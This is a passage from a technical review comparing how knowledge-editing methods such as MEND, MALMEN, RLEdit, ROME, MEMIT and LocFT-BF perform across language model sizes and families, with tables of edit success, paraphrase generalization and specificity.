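Mitchell and colleagues tested the editors on models from 82 million to 11 billion parameters. Their edit success, in percent, averages over the original prompt and its rewordings:

| Model | Task | Fine-tuning | KE | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2 (82M) | text generation | 29 | 25 | 86 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | text generation | 55 | 0 | 81 |
| GPT-J (6B) | text generation | 80 | 1 | 88 |
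| BART-base (139M) | zsRE questions | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| T5-XL (2.8B) | zsRE questions | 58 | 3 | 88 |
| T5-XXL (11B) | zsRE questions | 87 | 4 | 89 |

KE almost never succeeded on models of 2.7 billion parameters or more. MEND worked at every size but did not clearly improve as models grew. The clearest comparison is between T5-XL and T5-XXL, which belong to the same family and had the same question-answering training. MEND scored one point higher on the larger model. BART is harder to compare with T5 because it had already been trained on zsRE itself.

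Plain fine-tuning improved most as models grew. MEND's lead over it shrank from 57 points on distilGPT-2 to 26 on GPT-Neo and 8 on GPT-J, and from 30 on T5-XL to 2 on T5-XXL. Fine-tuning scored 87% on T5-XXL, the only model in the comparison with more than 10 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract calling MEND the only approach that effectively edits models of that size. If the raw gradient already gives a good edit in a large model, a network that corrects the gradient has less room to improve it.

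MEND's side effects were smaller on GPT-J than on GPT-Neo. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went up by 0.031 on GPT-J and by 0.057 on GPT-Neo. The edits in these text-generation tests trained the model to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens generated by distilGPT-2, rather than to change a fact. On both T5 models, every editor lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to compare the two sizes. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the T5 models had not finished learning to answer questions, in which case an edit would also give them a little more training on that task.

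They also expected variants of MEND to work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the evidence was indirect. A version that uses fewer resources, by transforming only the shorter of the two vectors, did nearly as well on distilGPT-2 and BART-base, the smallest GPT-style and question-answering models in the table.

CounterFact gives a less flattering picture, because it checks facts close to the edited one. The ROME paper reports these scores for MEND:

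| Measure | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Paraphrase generalization | 65.4 | 53.6 |
| Specificity | 37.9 | 53.9 |

The combined score is 5.3 points higher on GPT-J. Specificity is 16 points higher, but paraphrase generalization is 11.8 points lower. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these two scores and edit success, so edit success must have been about 97% to 99% on both models. The edits therefore succeeded about equally often in the two models, but in GPT-J they affected fewer other prompts, both rewordings that should change and neighbouring facts that should not. Model size may not be the cause, because the two models also differ in design and training data, and each had a separately trained editor.

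MEND's low specificity on CounterFact probably comes from its training loss. The locality term uses randomly drawn inputs, which rarely concern anything close to the edited fact. When an edit changes a country's prime minister, for example, MEND has been trained mostly to preserve unrelated facts, such as Messi's team, and very little to preserve similar ones, such as another country's prime minister.

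### Training an editor on consequences

The edit term has a similar gap, because it rewards only rewordings of the edited fact. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) replaces the rewordings with questions whose answers depend on the new fact. If the edit states that Keir Starmer is prime minister, a training question might be "In which year was the prime minister born?" *PropMEND* also takes the gradient over the whole sentence that states the fact, while MEND uses only the answer.

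In one experiment, each edit introduced an invented person or company. For example, after an edit stating that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, the model had to name the currency of the country where he was born. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, PropMEND got 64.0% of such questions right, compared with 16.0% for MEMIT and 12.3% for standard MEND. Stating the fact in the prompt instead gave 63.1%. Most of PropMEND's gain comes from the questions used to train it. In a version that edits fewer layers, training on rewordings of the edited facts instead cut accuracy from 56.7% to 10.6%.

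PropMEND did much worse on material that its training had not covered. Accuracy was 34.7% when the real-world entities were new to the editor, 33.3% when the relations were new, and 17.7% when both were. Liu and colleagues then enlarged the hypernetwork from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edits, and increased the number of training examples from 4,000 to 30,000. Accuracy rose to 98.5% on familiar entities and relations but barely changed, at 17.8%, when both were new. The larger editor seems to have learned the training relations more thoroughly without learning how consequences follow in general.

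Results were similar on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All of these tests used single edits, and none used a model large enough to show whether propagation gets easier with size.

### Many edits at once

MEND makes several edits at once by computing a change for each and adding the changes together. On BART-base, this gave 97% edit success for 5 simultaneous edits, 89% for 25 (the paper's text gives 96%) and 67% for 125.

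Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, explain the decline as cancellation. Each weight change is right for its own key, but it also affects the output for every other key that overlaps with it. For example, in a layer with a single output number, one edit might need to raise the output by 1 for the key (1, 0), and another to lower it by 1 for the key (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the layer's weights makes the first edit, and adding (−0.6, −0.8) makes the second. Adding both changes the weights by (0.4, −0.8), which raises the output by only 0.4 for the first key and lowers it by only 0.4 for the second, so each edit loses 60% of its effect.

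Their editor, MALMEN, keeps MEND's network but combines the changes by least squares. Let the columns of *U* be the keys, and let the columns of *D* be the output changes that the separate edits would have made on their own keys. MALMEN looks for the single change *S* that minimizes

$$\lVert SU - D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert S \rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$S = D U^{T}(U U^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

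In the small example with λ = 0, this gives the row (1, −2), which changes the outputs by exactly 1 and −1. This row is larger than the simple sum, so it changes the outputs for other keys more. A positive λ limits this effect.

MALMEN's formula is the same as MEMIT's, except that λ*I* replaces *C*₀, the statistics MEMIT collects from ordinary text. MALMEN therefore doesn't need MEMIT's long pass over Wikipedia, but it has to learn from its training loss which changes are harmless.

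Tan and colleagues made 512 simultaneous edits to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Edit success was 52.2% when they summed the changes computed for each edit and 99.7% when they combined them using least squares. On GPT-J, their least-squares method, MALMEN, reached 99.7% edit success and 92.8% paraphrase generalization with 8,192 edits. Their largest test on GPT-J, with 16,384 edits, took MALMEN 12.25 hours, including training the editor, and MEMIT 33.75 hours.

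They also report that every editor they tested did better on the larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J, than on BERT-base and GPT-2. The tasks and architectures differ, so this is only rough evidence about the effect of size. But larger models would be expected to do better when the edits number in the thousands, because a matrix can give exact outputs for at most as many independent keys as a key has entries. A key has 3,072 entries in BERT-base and 16,384 in GPT-J, so 4,096 edits are too many for an exact fit in BERT-base but not in GPT-J.

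### Edits one after another

MALMEN solves the problem for a single batch. A long sequence of edits causes a different failure, because the hypernetwork learned from gradients of the original model, and each edit moves the weights further from that model. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hypernetwork editors tend to fail after about 100 sequential edits.

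Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences. They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the hypernetwork is the agent, its action is a weight change, and the state is the current model together with the next fact. The reward for edit *t* is

$$r_t = -\big(L_t + \sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1} \mu^{\,t-i} L_i + \eta \lVert \Delta_t \rVert^2\big)$$

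*L*ₜ is a MEND-style loss for the current edit. The sum covers the previous *k* edits, counting older ones less, and the last term penalizes large weight changes. Li and colleagues update the hypernetwork's parameters from the total reward only after it has made all the edits in the sequence. Its training therefore includes gradients from models that already contain many edits.

After 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 20, edit success was 89.4% for RLEdit, 9.9% for MALMEN and zero for MEND. AlphaEdit reached 86.8%. When Li and colleagues retrained MALMEN's hypernetwork for each new edit to keep it up to date with the weights, edit success rose only to 12.2%, so out-of-date gradients can't be the whole problem. Later edits presumably also overwrite earlier ones, which RLEdit's check on previous edits should prevent.

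UltraEdit drops the trained network altogether. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, start from the same ingredients as MEND, a layer's input *h* and the gradient at its output. They rescale both with a running mean and standard deviation that they update after every batch. Then they solve a least-squares problem like MALMEN's, with the target for each edit set to

$$-\eta \lVert \tilde{h} \rVert^2\, \tilde{v}$$

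where *h̃* and *ṽ* are the rescaled input and gradient. This is the output change that one plain gradient step on the rescaled vectors would produce. UltraEdit is thus close to MALMEN with a simple rescaling where the hypernetwork used to be.

The rescaling has to adapt as the model changes. When Gu and colleagues froze the running statistics, edit success after 20,000 zsRE edits, averaged over three models, fell from 84.5% to 1.1%. On Llama-3-8B, UltraEdit and RLEdit scored about the same (90.1% and 91.3%), which raises some doubt about how much the trained network contributes, at least to edit success on models of this size.

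### From 7 to 14 billion parameters

Li and colleagues tested RLEdit on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show an effect of size. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, then had a language model judge the edited models' free-form answers.

An editor also needs to know which layers to change, and the 14B model has 48 layers where the 7B model has 28. Yang and colleagues tried keeping the same layer numbers, which puts the edit relatively lower in the bigger model, and keeping the same relative depth:

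| Editor and measure (%) | 7B | 14B, same layer numbers | 14B, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit, edit success | 37.3 | 8.9 | 30.5 |
| RLEdit, paraphrase generalization | 24.9 | 5.7 | 19.6 |
| UltraEdit, edit success | 44.1 | 12.5 | 34.2 |
| UltraEdit, paraphrase generalization | 19.0 | 8.1 | 22.3 |

Edit success fell for both editors in every comparison, but most of the drop comes from the choice of layer. When the edited layers were at the same relative depth as in the 7B model, RLEdit lost 6.8 points instead of 28.4, and UltraEdit lost 9.9 instead of 31.6. UltraEdit's generalization was slightly higher than on the 7B model. Yang and colleagues conclude that both editors scale badly, but neither rule for choosing layers involved a search for the best ones at 14B, so a search might close more of the gap.

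The remaining difference is smaller than some differences between models of nearly equal size. After 3,000 zsRE edits in the same paper, RLEdit's success was 66.7% on Llama-3-8B and 26.1% on Mistral-7B. The 14B model can clearly learn the facts, since LocFT-BF, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning method, had about 99% edit success at both sizes. LocFT-BF trains on the edits repeatedly, while RLEdit and UltraEdit apply a single computed change for each batch. A computed change may depend more on settings that suit one particular model.

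*HiEdit* (2026), which adds hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes hypernetwork methods as working on a range of influential layers that researchers identify before editing. A range that suits a 7B model can evidently be a poor choice for a 14B model.

Gu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about UltraEdit, reporting that it keeps its accuracy on Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B. Their experiment includes no smaller model from either family, so it shows that UltraEdit can work at 27 billion parameters but not how its accuracy changes as a model grows. They also report 90.1% on Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits, counting exact matches with the target. Yang and colleagues measured 34.9% on the same model and dataset after only 3,000 edits, and their stricter scoring rule probably explains most of the difference.

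Related work suggests that hypernetworks can benefit from a larger target model. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks of 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters to store a large, fixed collection of facts in an adapter, a small set of added weights. Enlarging the language model improved the results substantially more than enlarging the hypernetwork did. However, the study explicitly excludes knowledge editing, and its hypernetworks didn't have to overwrite old answers or handle a stream of new edits.

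## Edit success and paraphrase generalization as models grow

The papers that introduced ROME and MEMIT each tested their method on two sizes of model, and the results point in opposite directions. When Meng and colleagues made single ROME edits, the larger model did slightly better. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits at once, the larger model did slightly worse. All the figures below are for CounterFact under the lenient rule:

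| Experiment | Model | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase generalization (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ROME edits | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 89.2 |
| Single ROME edits | GPT-J (6B) | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.5 |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits | GPT-J (6B) | 98.9 | 88.6 | 85.8 |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits | GPT-NeoX (20B) | 97.2 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

### Looking past the ceiling

Edit success this close to 100% cannot show whether model size matters. The lenient rule also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so an edit could become much stronger without changing the score.

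The ROME paper also reports the average gap between the probability of the new, false object and that of the old one, which shows how large the new object's lead is. On the original prompts, ROME's gap was 97.9 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 99.4 in GPT-J, again close to the maximum. On reworded prompts, it was 62.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 74.1 in GPT-J. ROME edits therefore carried over to rewordings better in GPT-J, by more than the 2.7-point rise in the paraphrase score suggests. GPT-J also started from a lower baseline, giving the false object the higher probability on 18.6% of reworded prompts before any edit, compared with 24.7% for GPT-2 XL.

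The other editors in that experiment did not all improve, although each had at least 97% edit success on both models:

| Editor | Paraphrase generalization, GPT-2 XL (%) | Paraphrase generalization, GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 48.7 | 47.9 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 53.6 |

Not all four editors generalized better on the larger model, which suggests that size alone doesn't improve generalization. The two models also differ in more than size, as noted in the earlier comparison of MEND's scores.

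*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* offers a cleaner comparison. It covers the same two models plus two sizes of Qwen3, and it scores the share of answer tokens that are the model's top choice, which leaves more room for differences to appear. Edit success on CounterFact was at least 98.8% in every case below, but paraphrase generalization varied widely:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
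|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 46.7 | 83.8 | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 62.6 | 63.3 | 37.3 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.3 | 62.9 | 86.3 | 32.3 |

Under the stricter rule, ROME scores 37 points higher on GPT-J than on the other model, compared with less than 3 points higher under the lenient rule. But AlphaEdit, which edits the same kind of matrix, did about equally well on both models. The gap is therefore more likely to come from ROME's settings suiting GPT-J better than from GPT-J being easier to edit.

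Within the Qwen3 family, ROME and AlphaEdit both scored about 7 points higher on the larger model than on the smaller one. They also scored 4 to 5 points higher on zsRE, but much of that gain is probably because the 8B model already scored 3 points higher on those reworded questions before editing. This is the best available evidence that locate-then-edit methods generalize somewhat better in larger models, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

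Fine-tuning's score instead fell sharply, from 86.3% to 32.3%. Its specificity rose from 41% to 89%, so the edits to the 1.7B model seem to have been much stronger and to have affected both reworded and unrelated prompts. The drop looks more like an effect of training strength than of model size.

### Ten thousand edits at once

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with MEMIT and got 79.9% edit success and 66.2% paraphrase generalization. With MEMIT, paraphrase generalization rises to 88.6% at 6 billion parameters, then falls to 82.2% at 20 billion.

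The rise probably has to do with capacity, as with MALMEN's large batches. A key has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL, fewer than the 10,000 edits, and 16,384 in GPT-J. If so, a larger model helps when there are too many edits for the smaller one, and we would have no reason to expect the same benefit for a single edit.

The fall from GPT-J to GPT-NeoX is harder to interpret because Meng and colleagues used different settings for the two models. MEMIT limits how far it moves the residual stream towards the new answer. The limit was three quarters of the original vector's length in GPT-J but three tenths in GPT-NeoX. In GPT-NeoX, the search for the target vector also ran for 20 steps instead of 25, the edit covered five layers instead of six, and λ, the weight on preserving old facts, was higher. All four differences would tend to weaken the edits to GPT-NeoX.

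However, weaker edits should disturb other facts less, and specificity fell by about 10 points in both models, so the settings may not be the whole explanation. Testing this would require running GPT-NeoX with GPT-J's settings, or searching properly for the best settings on both.

After 10,000 sequential edits, ROME's edit success was 50.3% on GPT-2 XL and 50.2% on GPT-J. Chance is 50% under the lenient rule, so both models had in effect stopped working, and ROME's results in this test don't show a difference between the two model sizes.

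Gangadhar and Stratos also tested their own fine-tuning recipe on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It trains only on the answer tokens and adds two kinds of examples: the edited prompts with random text in front, and unrelated facts that should stay the same. Edit success was 98.8% on both models, while paraphrase generalization was 86.5% on GPT-2 XL and 93.6% on GPT-J. Both runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Training all of GPT-2 XL's weights raised its paraphrase score to 91.2%, which closed about two thirds of the gap with GPT-J's LoRA score.

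Training settings can easily produce an apparent effect of model size. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found a large difference between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL when it used LoRA to make large batches of zsRE edits. It attributes the difference to training settings that were tuned for batches of 16 edits and did not suit GPT-2 XL with larger batches.

### How free generation lowers the scores

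Most of these figures come from scoring rules that do not require the model to write an answer. To test how much of the reported success would remain if it had to, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. They edited the right answers into models that had answered wrongly. The 38.5% success rate mentioned earlier is the average for six editing methods on Llama-2-7B-chat.

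A low score on a new benchmark could mean that its questions are harder or that its scoring is stricter. Yang and colleagues separated the two by scoring single edits both ways on QAEdit and on the two older datasets. They used up to six editors on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The averages, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Success, usual scoring | Success, free generation | Paraphrase, usual scoring | Paraphrase, free generation |
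|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

Edit success fell by 41 to 57 points on every dataset under a stricter protocol, later named WILD, which combines free generation with instructions placed before the question. Because the drop occurred on every dataset, the scoring method affects the results far more than the questions do. Yang and colleagues found that teacher forcing and cutting the output to the target's length inflate the usual scores the most.

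The losses varied widely between methods. On zsRE questions with Llama-3-8B, ROME's edit success fell from 99.6% to 82.0%, while GRACE, which stores edits outside the model's original weights, fell from 99.9% to 3.6%. Models edited with GRACE often gave the right answer and then kept writing until they contradicted it.

Part of that problem is easy to fix. Many editing programs leave out the token that marks the end of an answer, so the edited model never learns where to stop. In their later work on fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues added this token to the target answers for every editor.

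The three models in the QAEdit results are too close in size to show a trend. Most editors score well below 100% when the model generates its answers freely, so running the same test on larger models would reveal any trend. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success was only about 10%.

### Fine-tuning from 7 to 72 billion parameters

LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method that reached about 99% edit success on both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, was tested on the longest series of model sizes. Earlier editing studies usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without returning to it. The main idea of LocFT-BF is to train in the same order as ordinary fine-tuning, which goes through the whole set of facts several times (each pass is an epoch) and updates the weights on small groups of examples, called mini-batches.

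Yang and colleagues tested the effect of training order on Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 zsRE facts split into five groups of 200. With fact-by-fact training, success on the first group had dropped to 51% by the end of training, while the last group scored 96%. When training went through all the facts repeatedly, every group ended between 97% and 99%, because the model kept seeing the earlier facts and the later ones no longer overwrote them.

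LocFT-BF also restricts training to one place in the model. To choose it, Yang and colleagues tried five options in every layer of three models: the whole layer, the attention component, the MLP, and each of two MLP matrices. Nearly every location gave almost perfect edit success, so they chose mainly by how well the model kept its general abilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, they chose the MLP's output matrix in layer 6 of 28, counting from 0.

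Repeating that search on a 72B model would have cost too much. Yang and colleagues instead tried layer 6 in every model, and then the layer at the same relative depth, which is layer 19 of 80 in Qwen2.5-72B. They made 1,000 zsRE edits to each model and scored the answers by free generation:

| Measure and edited layer (%) | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success, layer 6 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.6 |
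| Edit success, same relative depth | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Paraphrase generalization, layer 6 | 83.4 | 78.8 | 70.0 | 65.3 |
| Paraphrase generalization, same relative depth | 83.4 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 68.3 |

A 72B model can learn new facts through edits to a single matrix. This is a stronger result than ROME's 100%, since the model here has to write the right answer and then stop. But paraphrase generalization fell by 15 to 18 points between 7B and 72B. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance cannot explain the fall. Most of the fall happened between 7B and 32B, and when the edits were made at the same relative depth, generalization did not drop further from 32B to 72B.

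Yang and colleagues' claim that the method scales to 72B parameters with stable performance holds for edit success and roughly for general abilities, but not for paraphrase generalization. In the 72B model, about a third of the edits that succeeded with one wording failed with another.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues made up to 100,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Edit success stayed near 100%, but paraphrase generalization declined as the number of edits grew.

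No comparable series exists for ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Conference slides by Yang and colleagues (April 2026) attribute the lack of results beyond 7B to the complexity of these methods, and their paper mentions the large matrices they must compute in advance. The method described earlier for estimating *C* with less compute would remove part of that obstacle.

### Why paraphrase generalization might fall

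One possible cause is that the larger models were edited at poorly chosen layers. Only the 7B model had its own layer search, and the choice of layer strongly affects paraphrase generalization. In the three models that Yang and colleagues searched, paraphrase generalization peaked in the early layers, roughly 3 to 8, dipped in the middle and rose again later. If the 72B model has similar peaks, layers 6 and 19 could both lie outside them.

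A bad location could explain some of the drop, but two facts count against it explaining all of it. The search on the 7B model gave priority to general abilities over paraphrases, so the location it found was not necessarily the best one for paraphrases either. In the 72B model, layers 6 and 19 are far apart but gave similar scores, 65.3% and 68.3%, so both guesses would have to be about equally bad for location to explain the whole drop.

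Training only one matrix may also limit LocFT-BF more in Qwen2.5-72B than in Qwen2.5-7B, because the matrix holds about 0.3% of the parameters in the 72B model and 0.9% in the 7B model. In the search, training a whole layer or a whole MLP gave better paraphrase generalization than training one MLP matrix. Training several layers of the 72B model could test this explanation, though doing so damaged general abilities when Yang and colleagues tried it on smaller models.

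Another possible explanation is that the training data contains only one question per fact. A model can learn to answer "To whom was Grete Stern married?" without learning to answer "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in LLaDA, a model that fills in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. Fine-tuning with limited side effects gave almost perfect edit success on CounterFact but low generalization, which the paper interprets as overfitting to the wording of the edit.

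Training on extra wordings of each prompt helps a great deal. On GPT-J, Gangadhar and Stratos raised CounterFact paraphrase generalization from 62.1% to 92.5% by adding 15 versions of each prompt with random text in front. With five such versions per edit, Yang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's CounterFact score from 11.8% to 44.9%. CounterFact's reworded prompts often begin with irrelevant text, so this training suits that test particularly well, and real rewordings of a question may be harder to learn.

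Every model in the Qwen2.5 series was trained on one question per fact, including the 7B model that scored 83.4%, so the lack of rewordings can explain the decline with size only if it hurts larger models more. That is plausible, because a larger model may be able to fit the exact question with a smaller, more specialized change. Training both the 7B and 72B models on several wordings of each question would show whether the gap between them closes.

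Small details of the training program can matter as much as any of these causes. Yang and colleagues reran LocFT-BF with 3,000 edits in LlamaFactory, a widely used fine-tuning library. Paraphrase generalization rose from 49.6% to 71.4% for Mistral-7B on zsRE, and from 33.2% to 71.5% for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact. They think the gains come from low-level differences, such as whether the program averages the loss over tokens or over examples. For Qwen2.5-7B on zsRE, the closest match to the series above, generalization changed by only 1.3 points. Larger models may still be more sensitive to such details.

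Larger models do not seem to be worse at recognizing that two questions mean the same thing, since in-context editing works better on rewordings as models grow. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the paraphrase score rose from 0.42 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.71 for a 3B Llama model to 0.81 for an 8B one. If the same holds at 72B, the problem with rewordings must lie in how fine-tuning writes the fact into the weights.

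A drop at 70 billion parameters also appears with an editor called OnceEdit, from *One for All* (2025). OnceEdit puts the new facts into a separate plug-in model and combines its predictions with those of the model that needs updating. With 200 edits, the results were:

| Dataset and measure | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, edit success | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| zsRE, paraphrase generalization | 0.90 | 0.75 |
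| CounterFact, edit success | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| CounterFact, paraphrase generalization | 0.91 | 0.72 |

LocFT-BF edits succeeded in the 72B model but did not always generalize to new wordings. With OnceEdit, both success and generalization fell, so more of the edits failed outright. Perhaps the plug-in model is less able to override a larger model that gives the old answer a high probability. OnceEdit does not change the larger model's weights, so its results provide little evidence about whether facts in those weights are harder to edit.

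Results within model families suggest that paraphrase generalization improves modestly with size up to about 8 billion parameters for locate-then-edit methods, and declines beyond 7 billion for fine-tuning at a single location. No study has run the same method over the whole range, so the apparent turning point may only reflect the change of method. Training on a single wording, in combination with a restricted location, seems to me the most likely explanation for the decline, but no experiment has yet varied either one at 72B.

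### Model family can matter more than size

Models of nearly the same size can differ far more than the 7B and 72B models in the Qwen2.5 series. Yang and colleagues made 3,000 zsRE edits in sequence to three models and measured edit success by free generation:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 24.3 | 39.6 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |

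AlphaEdit worked on most facts in Llama-3-8B and almost none in the other two models. Anyone who compared Llama-3-8B with a larger Qwen model would see a sharp drop in edit success and might wrongly attribute it to size. Qwen2.5-7B is not hard to edit in general, since MEMIT did better on it than on either of the other models, and LocFT-BF succeeded on all three.

AlphaEdit's poor results seem to come from long sequences of edits. In the Qwen3 comparison above, its edit success on CounterFact was about 99% at both sizes. A plausible cause is AlphaEdit's fixed cut-off for deciding which directions are free. The eigenvalues it compares with that cut-off depend on the size of a model's internal activations, so the same cut-off could leave many usable directions in one model and few in another. The dataset also matters. With 3,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit scored 94.3% on Llama-3-8B, 6.7%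 on Mistral-7B and 32.2% on Qwen2.5-7B.

Paraphrase generalization varies between model families even when edit success does not. LocFT-BF scored 75.8% on reworded zsRE questions with Llama-3-8B, 74.4% with Qwen2.5-7B and 49.6% with Mistral-7B. The 26-point gap between Llama and Mistral is larger than the decline from 7B to 72B within Qwen2.5. In-context editing shows a similar spread, with paraphrase scores of 0.42 for Mistral-7B and 0.71 for the smaller 3B Llama model.

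### ROME on a broader test

A wider set of questions makes it even harder to find a simple trend. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built a benchmark of 311,000 entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, covering 25 subject areas. Its generalization questions go well beyond rewordings. Some use another name for the subject, some reverse the relation, and some chain several facts together. For single ROME edits, the results were:

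| Measure (%) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 92.0 | 99.0 | 75.8 |
| Generalization before editing | 28.0 | 33.0 | 51.8 |
| Generalization after editing | 35.8 | 45.3 | 51.4 |

On UniEdit, generalization after editing rises steadily with model size, but so does the score before any edit. Most of UniEdit's facts are true, and larger and newer models already get more of them right. Editing added 7.8 points to the generalization score in GPT-2 XL, 12.3 in GPT-J and nothing in Llama-3.1-8B, which also had the lowest edit success.

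Even these gains depend on the experimental setup. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, which shares several authors with UniEdit, also reports results for ROME on that benchmark. In its tests, the edits added 30.6 points in GPT-2 XL and 32.1 in GPT-J, far more than in the earlier paper. In Qwen3, they added 17.6 points at 1.7B and 19.2 at 8B. This difference is much smaller than the one between the two papers' results for the same model.

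## What else an edit changes, in small and large models

An edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may also make it place the Louvre there, or change what it writes about the tower's builder or height. After enough edits, the model may be unable to do arithmetic or answer anything at all. Neighbouring subjects, other facts about the edited subject, and general abilities each need their own test, because an editing method can do well on one and badly on another, but papers often report all three kinds of damage under the single heading of specificity.

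### Neighbouring subjects

Random questions rarely detect damage to neighbouring subjects, because few of them are about those subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a million questions correctly, and that an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in another city spoils 50 of its answers about other Paris landmarks. A question drawn at random from that million has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting a spoiled answer.

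CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts avoid this problem because they cover only subjects that share the edited subject's old object. Meng and colleagues expected an edit to damage answers about these subjects most, because a model represents them with vectors close to the edited subject's, and a weight change mostly affects inputs that resemble the edited one.

The measured side effects of an edit depend heavily on the test questions. In GPT-2 XL, five editors (ROME, MEND, KE and two kinds of fine-tuning) all scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on zsRE's unrelated questions, compared with 24.2% before editing. On CounterFact's neighbours, the same five scored between 30.9% and 75.4%, compared with 78.1% before editing. The zsRE questions are also a weak test because the unedited model gets only a quarter of them right, and an edit can't lower the score on the rest.

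The raw neighbourhood scores suggest that ROME does less harm in a larger model, with 75.4% on GPT-2 XL and 78.9% on GPT-J. But GPT-J also scored higher before editing, so the loss from each model's own baseline is a better measure:

| Edits | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Points lost | Share of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ROME edits | GPT-2 Large (774M) | 75.7 | 73.4 | 2.3 | 3.0% |
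| Single ROME edits | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 78.1 | 75.4 | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Single ROME edits | GPT-J (6B) | 83.0 | 78.9 | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits | GPT-J (6B) | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 | 11.7% |
| 10,000 MEMIT edits | GPT-NeoX (20B) | 81.6 | 70.8 | 10.8 | 13.2% |

Measured this way, the larger model loses slightly more in every comparison. The difference is within the margin of error for MEMIT but probably real for ROME, because *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with narrower margins of error and again found a loss of 2 to 3 points in GPT-2 XL and about 4 in GPT-J. Still, these losses are small, and the two models differ in more than size.

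Results from other editors show how easily settings can make the larger model look better or worse. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score by 37.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 72.7 for GPT-J, the larger model, while MEND lowered it by 40.2 and 29.1. Fine-tuning with limited weight changes lowered it by 7.8 and 4.4 points, but GPT-J's smaller drop may not reflect its size, because Meng and colleagues had made the limit ten times tighter for GPT-J after a search for good settings.

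### When the text mentions the edited subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts leave out the subject of the edit. Real text often mentions several subjects together, and an edit can do much more harm there. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give an example in which a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 Medium. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such associations "loud facts".

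Their harder test, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of every neighbourhood prompt. If an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a test prompt first states that her mother tongue is English and then asks for Montesquieu's native language. The right answer is still French. All edits were single edits, and the scores use the same lenient rule as before:

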